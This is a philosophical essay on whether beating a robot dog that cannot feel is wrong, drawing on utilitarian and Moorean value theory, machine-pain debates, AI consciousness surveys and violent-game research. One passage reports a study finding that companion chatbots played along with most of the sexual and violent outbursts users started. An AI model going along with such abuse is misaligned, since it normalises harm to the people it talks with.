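Smart admits that it is hard not to find the deluded sadist repugnant, and he tries to explain why. If somebody had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, cheese would now disgust us, though there would be nothing wrong with it. Sadists nearly always do harm, so we come to dislike sadism itself and don't notice that we really object to its effects. Smart thinks we would feel more kindly towards sadists if the laws of psychology ensured that their schemes always backfired and did a great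 deal of good. He concludes that pleasures are bad only when they cause harm to the person who has them or to others.

This explanation shows how we could find harmless sadism repugnant even if there were nothing bad about it. It doesn't show that there is nothing bad about it, and Smart doesn't insist on that. He believed that our ultimate moral principles express our attitudes, so he did not feel "very moved to argue" with someone who has an ultimate dislike of sadistic pleasure. He also thought the disagreement would make no practical difference, because in all actual cases sadism has effects bad enough to justify abhorring it. A lifelike robot dog may be an exception. Its owner can get something like sadistic pleasure without a victim, and unless this changes how he behaves afterwards, it lacks the bad effects that Smart thought justified abhorring sadism.

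The economist John Harsanyi, who was also a utilitarian, disagreed with Smart about malicious pleasures. He measured welfare by the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing, which aren't always the preferences they show. This might rule out a preference formed in a fit of rage, but probably not the owner's, since he planned his purchase and knows that the dog can't feel.

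Harsanyi went further and excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, though he still counted the people who hold them. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of sheer spite.

If the owner's preference is sadistic, Harsanyi excludes his ten units and the total falls to zero, but no lower. When a man tortures a real dog, Harsanyi can disregard the man's satisfaction and still condemn the act, because the dog's pain still counts. In the private case, there is nothing else to count. The owner ought to read his novel instead, since six is more than zero, but spending the hour doing nothing would be just as wrong as mistreating the robot.

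Harsanyi's exclusion may not apply here. His argument concerns a person who wants to hurt somebody else, and the owner has bought a machine that nobody can hurt. If the owner's preference involves no ill will towards anyone, his ten units count again.

### Moore's answer to Smart

The trouble so far has come from welfarism, which a consequentialist can reject. Hurka (2014) notes in *Value Theory* that a theory of good and evil states of affairs can count vice as an evil, alongside pain. A consequentialist who accepts such a theory can still tell people to bring about the best results, and can count the owner's state of mind as one of the results.

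Smart would regard this as cheating. He warns that if we let anything count as a state of affairs, even "the state of having just kept a promise", a deontologist who thinks we should keep promises simply because they are promises will count as a utilitarian. But a man's delight, unlike the state of having kept a promise, is an episode in his mind. It lasts for a certain time and can be more or less intense, and we can describe it without first deciding whether his act was right. If his pleasure can be one of the results, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also consider what he takes pleasure in.

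Moore, whom Smart was answering, thought that cruelty was bad in itself. In *The Ideal*, he tested this by imagining a universe containing only minds filled with the worst cruelty, with no hope that any of them would ever think about anything else. He concluded that this universe would be far worse than nothing at all. Smart ranks his own imagined universe, the one with the sadist, above an empty one.

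Moore located the badness in a whole made up of a thought about something and a feeling towards it. He held that the value of such a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so pleasure, which seems harmless alone, can make an evil state worse. When a man delights in a successful hatred, we don't think the hatred any less vile because he enjoys it. So Smart thinks the owner's greater enjoyment makes the world better, while Moore thinks it makes the world worse if the enjoyment is cruel.

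Moore gives two arguments that we object to cruelty itself, not just to the victim's pain. First, when the amount of pain is fixed, we still think that more delight in it makes things worse. Second, cruelty seems to him equally odious whether the pain "really exists or is purely imaginary". The second argument clearly covers Smart's sadist. It less clearly covers the owner, because imaginary pain could mean pain that someone wrongly believes in or pain that he only pictures. Moore's argument depends on what the person contemplates. The owner contemplates pain if he pictures a dog in agony while he swings the bat, even though he knows there is no pain, but not if he thinks only about the noise and the flying plastic.

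Moore offers another way to condemn the owner. He says that cruelty can also include "a delight in the bodily signs of agony", which is a love of something ugly. The robot is not in agony, but it displays the signs, and the owner seems to enjoy them. However, Moore defines the ugly as whatever it is evil in itself to contemplate with admiration, so we would have to know that admiring imitation agony is evil before we could call the imitation ugly. Some imitations of agony seem innocent to admire, as when an audience applauds an actor for a convincing death.

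### Hurka on loving evil

Thomas Hurka worked Moore's idea into a systematic theory, *Virtue, vice and value* (2001), which he also applied to the morality of fantasy. He treats virtue and vice as attitudes to other goods and evils. In the simplified form given by Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, the theory starts with two values and adds four rules:

- Pleasure is good and pain is evil.
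- Pleasure in something good is good, and pleasure in something evil is evil.
- Pain at something good is evil, and pain at something evil is good.

The account is recursive because its rules apply to their own results. If I enjoy your pain, my enjoyment is evil, and if a third person enjoys my malice, his enjoyment is evil too.

Hurka (2010) explains in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malicious, and that the evil usually outweighs the good. For example, we might count a sadist's pleasure as plus ten for the pleasure and minus fifteen for the malice, for a total of minus five. Hiller thinks it odd for one state to be both good and evil, so he excludes pleasures taken in other people's pleasures or pains from the rule that pleasure is good. The total for the sadist's pleasure is then minus fifteen.

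How bad the owner's enjoyment is depends on what he is enjoying. Hurka's *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001) distinguishes pure vices such as malice from vices of indifference such as callousness and vices of disproportion such as selfishness. The owner isn't callous, since there is no suffering for him to be indifferent to, and he isn't selfish, since he puts nobody else's good below his own. That leaves malice, the love of evil. A malicious person can want pain that never occurs, so the owner could be malicious even though the robot feels nothing, but only if he wants pain to occur or at least takes pleasure in the thought of it.

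Two owners could behave identically but take pleasure in different things. One is excited by picturing a real dog in agony, while the other likes hitting things that break. Breaking his own machine is neither good nor evil in itself, so the second man's pleasure is simply good, on Hurka's theory as much as on Smart's.

The man in the private case sounds more like the first owner, because he paid for a dog that cowers and cries out. If he would enjoy himself less with a dog that beeped instead, the appearance of pain is part of what he enjoys. Even that wouldn't prove that he loves pain, since people who watch horror films would also rather hear a scream than a beep, and most would be appalled to learn that the scream was real.

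Suppose he does love pain. On Moore's and Hurka's accounts, his enjoyment is evil, and the blows matter only as a way of producing it. If he could get just as much enjoyment from imagining the same scene, he would make the world just as bad without touching the robot. A consequentialist can therefore count his malice against the beating only to the extent that the beating increases the amount of malicious enjoyment. For this sort of reason, Hurka separates an act's rightness from its motive. He borrows Henry Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who brings a case out of personal malice. The prosecution may still be right, because it keeps a criminal from committing further crimes and deters others.

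### Bad for nobody

Welfarists reply that the supposed evil is bad for nobody. If the deluded sadist stopped gloating, no victim would be better off, and he would lose the only happiness in his universe. The same goes for the owner alone with his robot. A follower of Moore could say that the gloating is bad for the gloater, but this is the objective-list view again, and a welfarist can accept it. Otherwise the follower of Moore has to say that the world can be worse without being worse for anyone, and so reject claim 2, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent.

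The reply will not persuade anyone who finds Moore's verdict on the universe of cruel minds more believable than welfarism. But Moore's view has awkward consequences. If the owner's delight makes the world worse, then preventing it must be worth some real pain, perhaps a bruised paw or a moment's fright for a real dog. Smart accuses deontologists of heartlessness when they put an abstract rule ahead of preventing avoidable suffering, and a welfarist could make the same charge against Moore's followers. They can say that the amount of pain is tiny, but they can't say that it is zero unless they give real pain absolute priority over vice.

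Moore thought that adding pain to an evil state of mind makes the whole better, as long as the pain is not too intense, and he used this to defend vindictive punishment. Suppose the robot's battery burns the owner's hand, and he feels the pain but goes on gloating as happily as before. On Moore's view, the world may now be better than if the battery had stayed cool. A welfarist would say it is worse, because the only difference is the owner's pain.

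## What if the robot might feel pain?

In the private case, the robot dog feels nothing by stipulation. The owner of a real robot may be almost certain that it can't suffer, but anyone who thinks suffering matters has to take some account of the chance that he is wrong.

### Detecting damage, acting hurt and hurting

Suppose the robot dog has touch sensors under its plastic coat. When the bat lands, a sensor in one foreleg registers a force above a set limit, and the control software pulls the leg back and shifts the dog's weight onto the other three. So far the robot has only detected damage and reacted to it, much as a car detects a crash and inflates its airbags. The software then plays a yelp and lowers the head. This is pain behaviour, and an engineer could remove the yelp by deleting a sound file, without touching the sensor. Neither the damage detection nor the pain behaviour settles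 whether the robot feels pain.

In people, too, damage detection, pain behaviour and felt pain don't always occur together. A reflex can jerk your hand off a stove before you feel anything, an actor can howl without being in pain, and a patient who wakes up paralysed during surgery can be in agony without moving. In *Robot Pain*, Mandik separates the third-person aspects of pain, which I use to judge that somebody else is in pain, from the first-person aspects, which in a philosophical mood I might doubt that anyone else feels. A robot's sensors and yelps are third-person aspects. If hitting the robot is wrong because of pain, the robot must have pain in the first-person sense.

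The computer scientist Drew McDermott grants that it is logically possible for a computer to make exactly the same sensory discriminations as a person and experience nothing. But he argues that any intelligent robot would have something very much like consciousness, and that this is what we mean when we call ourselves conscious.

### Whether a machine could feel pain

Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, imagines trying to build such a machine to satisfy a sceptic. He starts with a program that describes pain. If a user types that an anvil has fallen on someone's foot, it prints that the victim hops about screaming, with a tear in his eye. The sceptic objects that there is no pain in the computer, but nobody expects a simulated hurricane to make them wet either. To get a machine that does things instead of describing them, Dennett imagines connecting the program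 to a body that trembles, whimpers and reports where it hurts. He also adds a light labelled "dull throb", which comes on whenever a person would feel one. The sceptic is still not satisfied, but has some difficulty saying what is missing.

The essay, reprinted in Dennett's collection *Brainstorms*, then discusses how pain works in people. In his sketch, signals from an injury take two routes through the brain. An older, lower route makes pain awful, while a newer, higher one lets us say where it is and what it is like. Morphine acts mainly on the lower route, which fits patients' frequent reports that the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it.

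Most of us believe that someone who sincerely thinks he is in pain can't be wrong, and that pain is by its nature awful. The patient on morphine thinks he is in pain, yet nothing awful is happening to him, so the two beliefs can't both be true. Dennett concludes that no theory can fit everything we believe about pain. No engineer can build a robot that fits all those beliefs, but no human being fits them all either, and human beings obviously feel pain. He recommends that we give up looking for the essence of pain and let brain scientists find out which states normally produce its normal effects. An engineer could in principle build a robot with those states, and Dennett thinks that "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot" even if public opinion lagged behind.

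This is close to functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. A sundial and a digital watch have almost nothing physical in common, but both tell the time. If pain is also defined by its function, a robot running on silicon chips could feel it.

Mandik sets out what he considers the most convincing argument that robots could feel pain. In it, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips, each of which responds to its neighbours and affects them just as the old cell did. By the end you are a robot. If you had toothache at the start, no single chip would make it seem to you that the ache had gone, and if it still seems to you that you are in pain, you are. A sceptic will answer that the chips guarantee only that you keep complaining of toothache, but must then accept that your pain could fade away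 completely while you sincerely insisted that your tooth still hurt.

For the other side, Mandik adapts John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. A man whom doctors have made numb to pain memorises a program for acting hurt, and follows it so well that he groans whenever he sees a pin go into his arm. He doesn't seem to himself to be in pain, so running the program is apparently not enough for pain. Mandik thinks the most questionable step is the inference that the man isn't in pain because he doesn't seem to himself to be.

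Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, describes another standard objection to functionalism. Imagine that everyone on Earth had a phone and instructions for playing the part of one neuron, and that the whole network was connected to a robot body. The network would be organised like a brain, so functionalism implies that it could have a toothache, which many people find incredible. Functionalists reply that a microbe travelling through a human brain would find our toothaches just as incredible. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, develops Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any object counts as running any program if we can interpret its physical states however we like. On this argument, rocks would feel pain if running the right program were enough for pain.

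Some philosophers and scientists think that feeling requires a living body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for instance, connects feeling with the way organisms regulate themselves to stay alive. Practical Ethics' *Ethical biological naturalism and the case against moral status for AIs* (2023) takes a similar view, but its test is whether something duplicates the causal mechanisms involved, which an artefact might conceivably do.

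Dennett asks what difference a robot's material could make. A biochemical copy of a sceptic about robot pain would presumably feel pain, even if it was made in a laboratory. Dennett can think of only two reasons to deny that a copy made from other materials would feel pain too. Either inorganic materials can't support such sophisticated workings, or the biochemistry matters even when the workings are the same. He dismisses both as vitalism, the discredited idea that living matter has special powers. This seems unfair to the first, which is a claim about engineering and could turn out to be true.

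Under all of these theories, our robot dog is unlikely to feel pain. Functionalists have in mind a robot like Harry, from the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), whose internal information flow parallels ours on very different hardware. Human pain grabs attention, forms memories, disrupts concentration and changes what we want. A force sensor that triggers a loudspeaker does none of this, and the dog isn't alive either.

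### What the experts think

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 1%, but the mean was about 12% because some gave much higher figures. The public's median was 5%. For 2034, the median was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public, and for 2100 it was 70% and 60%. The survey's definition of subjective experience included seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so these are not estimates of the chance that a machine can suffer.

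Most AI researchers are not experts on consciousness. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh the evidence systematically, using a range of leading theories of consciousness instead of choosing one. They found that the evidence was against the large language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems was much stronger.

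*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes its own framework, explains how their model works. The model uses each theory of consciousness to calculate a probability from observable indicators, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more plausible theories. An indicator supports consciousness to the extent that conscious systems are more likely to have it than unconscious ones. A robot's yelp is therefore almost no evidence of consciousness, since a manufacturer can put one in any toy.

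Averaging can produce a figure that no single theory supports. Suppose theories with 90% of the weight give a robot no chance of being sentient, and the rest give it a 20% chance. The weighted average is 2%.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* concludes that nobody can answer the question with certainty given the current state of consciousness research. Even a positive answer might not settle the moral question, because "consciousness" is ambiguous when we apply it to things that aren't alive, as Wasserziehr (2025) warns in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun to assess possible welfare concerns about its AI, while Microsoft's head of AI has called research on the subject "premature, and frankly dangerous".

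### How large a chance is too large?

A welfarist can allow for this uncertainty by making one change to the sum for the private case. Let *b* be what the owner gains from the beating, compared with the next best thing he could do. Let *h* be what the robot would lose if it were sentient, and *p* the probability that it is. The robot's expected loss is *p* × *h*, so, leaving everyone else out of it:

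*expected change in welfare = b − (p × h)*

This is negative, and the rule forbids the beating, when *p* is greater than *b*/*h*. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 100, the threshold is 1%. The owner may then go ahead if *p* is 0.1%, because the expected loss is 0.1, but not if *p* is 5%, because the expected loss is 5. These values of *b* and *h* are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. But a sentient dog would plainly lose far more by being beaten to death than its owner would by finding something else to do, so he could be 98% sure that it felt nothing and still have to leave it alone.

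The owner may also gain less than it seems, because he might enjoy hitting a punchbag nearly as much. In that case *b* might be only 0.1, and the threshold would drop to 0.1%. On the other hand, *p* has to be the probability that *this* robot suffers when he hits it. A robot dog that used a large language model to chat with its owner might conceivably be conscious without minding being hit.

Most people seem to want far more confidence than this rule requires. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median researcher wanted to be 65% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration, and the median member of the public wanted 67%. Those thresholds look too high, because a hunter who thinks there is a 40% chance that the shape in the bushes is a person should not fire.

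Jeff Sebo and Robert Long set a much lower bar. They argue that we should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they suggest one in a thousand as the cut-off. Other interests can still outweigh that consideration. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 100, a robot with exactly that chance would receive consideration, but its owner would still be allowed to beat it.

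In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch asks whether the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, rather than setting a numerical cut-off. If it does, he wants precautions in proportion to the risk, with panels of ordinary citizens helping to decide what is proportionate. A robot with a force sensor and a recorded yelp would probably not call for precautions.

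Tiny probabilities are a problem for the expected-harm rule. If a machine's pain could be a million times worse than a dog's, then, with *b* still at 1, a one in a hundred million chance that it feels pain would be enough to forbid the beating. We can hardly be sure that the chance is lower than that even for a printer. A cut-off like Sebo and Long's avoids this problem, but it can also make us ignore a serious risk. Suppose a factory crushes 100,000 robots of the same design, and there is a one in two thousand chance that robots of this design can suffer. Since the robots are all alike, probably either all of them suffer or none do. If we ignore each robot because its chance is below the cut-off, we ignore a one in two thousand chance of mass suffering.

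A more basic objection is that nobody knows what *p* is. With the illustrative numbers, the median AI researcher's estimate of 1% is exactly on the threshold and the mean of 12% is far above it, but neither estimate is about robot dogs. The rule is not much use as a calculation, though it is still sensible to follow when one side has very little to lose, as the owner does if he can buy a punchbag. In other cases, caution could mean a larger sacrifice. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, points out that people may spend time and money on robots when helping other people would do more good, and might even risk their lives to save a robot.

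### Judging robots by their behaviour

If we can't estimate the probability that a robot is sentient, perhaps we can decide how to treat it without that estimate. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that we agree has moral status, we ought to give the robot the same status. He isn't offering a theory of what pain is, and he allows that sentience may ultimately be why dogs matter. But we have never observed a dog's sentience, only behaviour such as yelping and recoiling. If that behaviour is good enough evidence in a dog, he thinks that to be consistent, we must either accept it in a robot or stop relying on it in dogs.

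Danaher asks us to imagine learning that someone's spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to conclude that the spouse no longer counted morally.

Danaher would also object to how the private case is set up. Philosophers call a being that behaves just as we do but feels nothing a "zombie", and he calls a *confirmed* zombie an "impossible hypothetical" because no evidence could outweigh the behaviour. But the robot dog might not pass his test, which requires consistent behaviour. If a friend limps into your office and you see him sprinting down the street the next day, you can conclude that he was faking. Similarly, a robot that yelps when hit with the bat, then trots up to the man a minute later wagging its tail, is not behaving like a dog in pain.

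Smids replies that we don't reason from behaviour alone. When a real dog screams, cowers and afterwards avoids the man who hit it, we conclude that it feels pain because pain best explains its behaviour. We can better explain a robot dog's reactions by the fact that its makers designed it to simulate them. We also know that the robot has no nerves, whereas a real dog shares our evolutionary ancestry and has a brain rather like ours. Smids contrasts the robot dog with robots that the engineer Kevin Warwick controls using neurons grown from rat foetuses, where the biology itself is some reason to take the possibility of consciousness seriously.

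Danaher anticipates part of this by observing that a genetically engineered child would have the same moral status as any other child, so being designed can't rule out moral status. Smids doesn't claim otherwise. He claims that a machine's yelp is poor evidence of pain when we know why the machine yelps and the reason has nothing to do with pain. This seems right, and it answers the charge of inconsistency, because we have no such explanation for a real dog's yelp.

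Köhler's objection uses a creature called Blockhead, which behaves exactly as you would because a chip inside it lists your response to every possible input. If a boulder were about to crush one of you, a bystander should clearly save you. Danaher can answer that he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and that Blockhead's workings are nothing like yours. But then, Köhler argues, he gives moral status to exactly those things that have minds according to functionalism. His view is plausible only if functionalism is, so we still have to argue about what minds are.

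Many people share the intuition behind Blockhead. Practical Ethics cites a report by the philosopher David Chalmers that most people would send a runaway trolley into five zombies to save one conscious human. Some philosophers accordingly hold that moral status requires consciousness. They can argue, without claiming direct knowledge of other minds, that only a very general scepticism would make us doubt that a real dog feels pain, whereas we doubt that a toy does because we know how it works.

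A rule that protects robots because of how they behave would also be easy to exploit. Mowbray, in *Moral Status for Malware! The Difficulty of Defining Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warns that criminals could write malware that fakes consciousness. A manufacturer could also make its robots fake consciousness to discourage customers from throwing away older models.

### When there is no doubt

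Taking a risk can be wrong even if nothing bad comes of it. A man who believes there is a 5% chance that his robot can suffer, and beats it to "death" for fun, resembles a drunk driver who happens to get home without hitting anyone. If the robot feels nothing, the beating looks like a wrong that harms nobody, which is a reason to doubt claim 2, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent. But the owner in the private case takes no such risk, because he knows that his dog can't feel. In his case *p* is zero, so the expected loss is zero however large *h* is.

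Lingering doubt about whether a robot dog feels pain can't explain why beating it seems wrong even when we stipulate that it feels nothing. If doubt explained the reaction, people should be more uneasy where there is more room for doubt. According to the findings of Shiller and colleagues, a large language model running in a plain grey box is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple robot in a furry coat. Yet it is the robot that people feel sorry for when someone hits it, because it cowers and yelps, which is hardly any evidence that it feels pain. Uncertainty may still give the owner of a sophisticated robot a good reason not to beat it.

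## Does cruelty to robots lead to cruelty to people?

Beating a robot dog that certainly feels nothing can still matter to beings that do feel, if it changes how the owner treats them. Defenders of the cruel habits argument think it does. Sparrow remarks that this is usually the first explanation people give for why mistreating a robot is wrong.

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, approaches the argument through the parents of small children. When a toddler kicks a robotic pet, the parents usually step in, partly because the toy was expensive but also because the child could easily equate kicking it with kicking a cat or another child. Darling thinks that even well-informed adults may blur the difference between alive and lifelike enough for the same worry to apply to them. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

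1. Lifelike robots set off the same responses in us that people and animals do, such as pity and a reluctance to hurt.
2. Practice shapes these responses, so if we keep overriding them they weaken.
3. Mistreating lifelike robots therefore makes us more likely to mistreat people and animals.
4. We ought not to make ourselves more likely to do that without a good reason.

A consequentialist can use this argument by replacing the zero in the sum for the private case with a negative number for the expected harm. If, as before, the owner would get ten units of enjoyment from beating the robot and six from reading a detective novel, the beating gains him four units. If a real dog would lose 1,000 units if he ever beat it, the novel is the better choice when beating the robot raises the chance of that by more than 4/1,000, or 0.4 percentage points. A Kantian can use the same psychological claim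 without calculating, since on Kant's view the owner ought not to damage dispositions that help him do his duty to other people.

Both argue against claim 4, that the act wrongs or harms nobody else. But they show only that claim 4 may be false, because a risk may not lead to harm. If the owner never hurts anyone, the objection must be that he was wrong to take the risk, as a drunk driver is.

The first step has the most support. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, a 2025 study of how people respond to robot abuse, cites brain-imaging research in which watching someone abuse a robot produced brain activity similar to, but weaker than, that produced by watching violence against a person. Darling describes an American colonel who called off a test of a six-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them, because he could not bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg. He called the test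 inhumane. Coghlan, Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, point out that people can respond this way without mistakenly believing that the robot has feelings, just as we pity characters in novels without believing that they feel anything. But killing off characters does not obviously make a crime writer more dangerous, so the second step needs separate evidence.

### The evidence from video games

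Both sides take much of their evidence from research on violent video games, whose players also attack lifelike things they know cannot feel. Sparrow calls the claim that enjoying a fantasy shapes our behaviour "massively and bizarrely controversial". Many social psychologists and some feminists find it obvious, while many scholars of games and culture say there is little evidence for it, and in particular little sign that violent media affect national rates of violent crime.

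The best evidence for an effect comes from longitudinal studies, which measure how much young people play violent games at one time and how aggressive they are later. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (Prescott et al., 2018) pooled such studies and found a standardised coefficient of 0.106, which fell to 0.078 with all the available controls. Roughly, if one teenager plays violent games a standard deviation more than another who is alike in the other respects measured, we can expect the first to score 0.078 of a standard deviation higher on aggression later.

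Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, repeated the exercise with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, after publishing their analysis plan. The overall effect was 0.059. It was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the studies that used more of the practices they considered best, such as independent ratings of each game's violence. Studies that tracked people for longer found slightly smaller effects, whereas a habit that builds up over time should produce larger ones.

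The two overall averages are fairly close, and much of the dispute is about what they mean. Christopher Ferguson, one of Drummond's co-authors and a long-standing critic of the supposed link, told Scientific American that the 2018 researchers "don't find much" and "just try to make it sound like they do". Drummond and colleagues decided beforehand that anything below 0.10 was too small to support a meaningful link. They acknowledge that this cutoff is debatable, and report that one reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2.

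For the cruel habits argument, 0.10 is not obviously the right threshold. In the consequentialist's sum, an increase of only 0.4 percentage points was enough, and a tiny average effect across millions of players could include some serious violence. However, these coefficients concern how much people play, while the owner beats one robot once. Scoring slightly higher on an aggression scale is also very different from beating a real dog with a bat.

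Another difficulty is that aggressive teenagers may choose violent games, rather than becoming aggressive by playing them. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, tried to separate the two explanations by surveying 3,010 Czech adolescents up to four times, six months apart. Adolescents who played more violent games were more aggressive than the others, but when an adolescent's exposure to violent games rose, no significant change in that person's aggression or empathy followed. The cruel habits argument requires a change within the person, because it claims that the owner will become worse than he was.

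Critics reanalysed the same data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). They objected to the original measures, the amount of missing data and the statistical model, and they found that people who played more violent games were much more likely to be aggressive. Within the same person, though, their model linked more violent play with less aggression. Their only result that helps the argument is that more violent play was linked to a later fall in cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel. They found no such fall in affective empathy, the tendency to share those feelings, which seems closer to the pity the argument is about.

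Another study has a similar history. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, interviewed 1,004 British adolescents and their carers under a preregistered plan and found no link between recent violent play and the carers' ratings of aggression. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reports a reanalysis that did find one, after its researchers recoded how violent the games were and removed what they saw as excessive statistical controls. The new measures may be better, but the researchers chose them after the first result was public, and preregistration exists to prevent that kind of freedom. Even if they are right, a link between recent play and recent behaviour does not show which caused which.

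Studies that test the effect of playing more directly also give the argument little support. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) tested people on aggression, empathy and many other measures before and after a long period of violent play. Other researchers list this study among those that found no significant effect. In *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) found that time spent on two shooting games did not measurably affect how aggressive players felt. If violent games make people more aggressive at all, the effect is probably small.

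A defender of the argument can reply that attacking a robot differs from playing a violent game, because the owner swings a real bat at a body that cowers in front of him. Flattery thinks a robot's physical presence probably affects us more than a character on a screen does. He also points out that no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave heavy players of violent games the equipment and opportunity to assault someone. This explains well why we lack evidence about serious violence, but it isn't evidence that attacking robots leads to it.

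Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a closer comparison, and there is considerable evidence that people who are violent to animals are more often violent to people. But Sweeney objects that this does not show which causes which, and Flattery accepts that in some people a lack of empathy may produce both. Robots raise the same problem. Darling told the MIT Alumni Association that in one of her studies, people with little empathic concern for others treated a robot differently from people with a lot of it. So people who mistreat robots may be more likely to hurt other people, even if mistreating robots did not make them more violent.

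### Spillover from machines to people

The most useful study would have some people mistreat a robot and others leave it alone, then compare how the two groups treated people or animals. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 publications and found little relevant data, most of it from a few psychological studies of people's attitudes to robots and other artificial entities.

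One recent experiment comes closer to testing this, although it used a chatbot rather than a robot. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges randomly assigned American supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while working with it on two tasks. Those in the blame group told it that it should feel ashamed of its answers. The participants then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had admitted to forgetting a critical product test. Raters who did not know each writer's group scored 151 of these emails from 1 to 5. The emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility, against 1.21 from people who had praised it, and 2.78 for disappointment, against 1.61.

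This is evidence of spillover into how people communicate, not just into their attitudes. But Bernays and colleagues report the difference between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone, so praise may have made people gentler while blame did nothing. They report no such difference for participants who expressed anger, although anger is closer to the mood of the man with the bat. The participants had also just spent several minutes telling a machine that its work was not good enough, and the email asked them to respond to someone else's poor work, so they may have carried over a way of giving feedback without becoming less sympathetic. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

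Recent research on robots mostly concerns how people judge mistreatment. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports an experiment in which parents gave average mistreatment ratings of 5.43 when they saw aggressive behaviour towards devices, which included a robot and a tablet, and 2.56 when the behaviour was neutral. They also felt more sympathy for the devices in the aggressive cases. The results support the first step of the argument that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone who behaves aggressively towards a device later treats a person worse.

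Evidence that people often abuse chatbots does little to answer the question. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that an automatic filter found extremely harmful content in about 27% of the dialogues it examined between users and companion chatbots. Users usually started it, and the chatbots played along with 60–70% of sexual and violent outbursts. The researchers warn that such exchanges can normalise abuse more widely. But they didn't measure how users treated other people, and their categories included sexual content and self-harm, so not all of the harmful content was mistreatment of the chatbot.

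The only direct evidence for the third step is therefore one short experiment with a chatbot and an imaginary colleague. There is no comparable result for people who beat robots.

### Letting off steam and learning to be kind

Taking out his rage on a robot might instead make a man calmer with his family. Many regular players of violent games believe that playing has this effect on them. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?* suggests that they mistake a better mood for a drop in aggressive feelings. An owner who says he feels much better after beating his robot for an hour could be making the same mistake.

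The 2026 reanalysis of the Czech data linked more violent play with less aggression in the same person, as the outlet hypothesis would predict. But the link could also arise because teenagers who were busy playing had less time to pick fights. In that case, reading a detective novel would curb a robot owner's aggression as well as mistreating the robot would. Darling has asked whether therapists could use robots to help people manage their behaviour, which is worth investigating but not yet established.

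Sparrow points out that the outlet hypothesis, which holds that abusing robots keeps people from abusing each other, assumes that robots can change how we behave. Its supporters therefore can't dismiss the cruel habits argument by denying that robots have such effects. Much of social robotics relies on the same assumption. If looking after a robot pet makes a child better at looking after a real one, then practice with machines carries over to animals. Sparrow warns that giving up this causal claim would damage the field in the long run. He also doubts that representations never affect conduct, because companies spend a great deal on advertising and it works.

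This point doesn't apply to every use of robots. A robot that teaches a child French vocabulary only needs to pass on information, as a recording could, and may do that without making the child any kinder or crueller. But a manufacturer that advertises its robot puppy as training in kindness should explain why kicking the puppy wouldn't be training in cruelty. One possible explanation is that kindness to a pet depends partly on skill and routine, such as remembering to feed it, while cruelty needs no practice.

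Practicing cruelty on robots may also affect children but not adults. Coghlan and colleagues think that young children are the most likely to be affected, because their characters are still forming. Darling's example also involves a toddler, who may not know that the robot is not alive. The owner in the private case, however, is an adult who knows that it isn't.

### A rule against cruel conduct

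Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks one of the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Unlike the consequentialist discussed so far, they don't have to show that this particular beating is likely to do harm. Brad Hooker, who developed the best-known recent version, counts the burden of teaching the rules to each new generation as well as the benefits of people accepting them.

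A narrow rule forbids cruelty to anything that can suffer, while a broad rule also forbids the same treatment of anything that convincingly seems to suffer. The owner breaks only the broad rule. If that is the better rule for people in general to accept, his act is wrong even if it makes him no more dangerous to anyone. A rule consequentialist who says this need not dispute claim 4. He rejects claim 2, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent.

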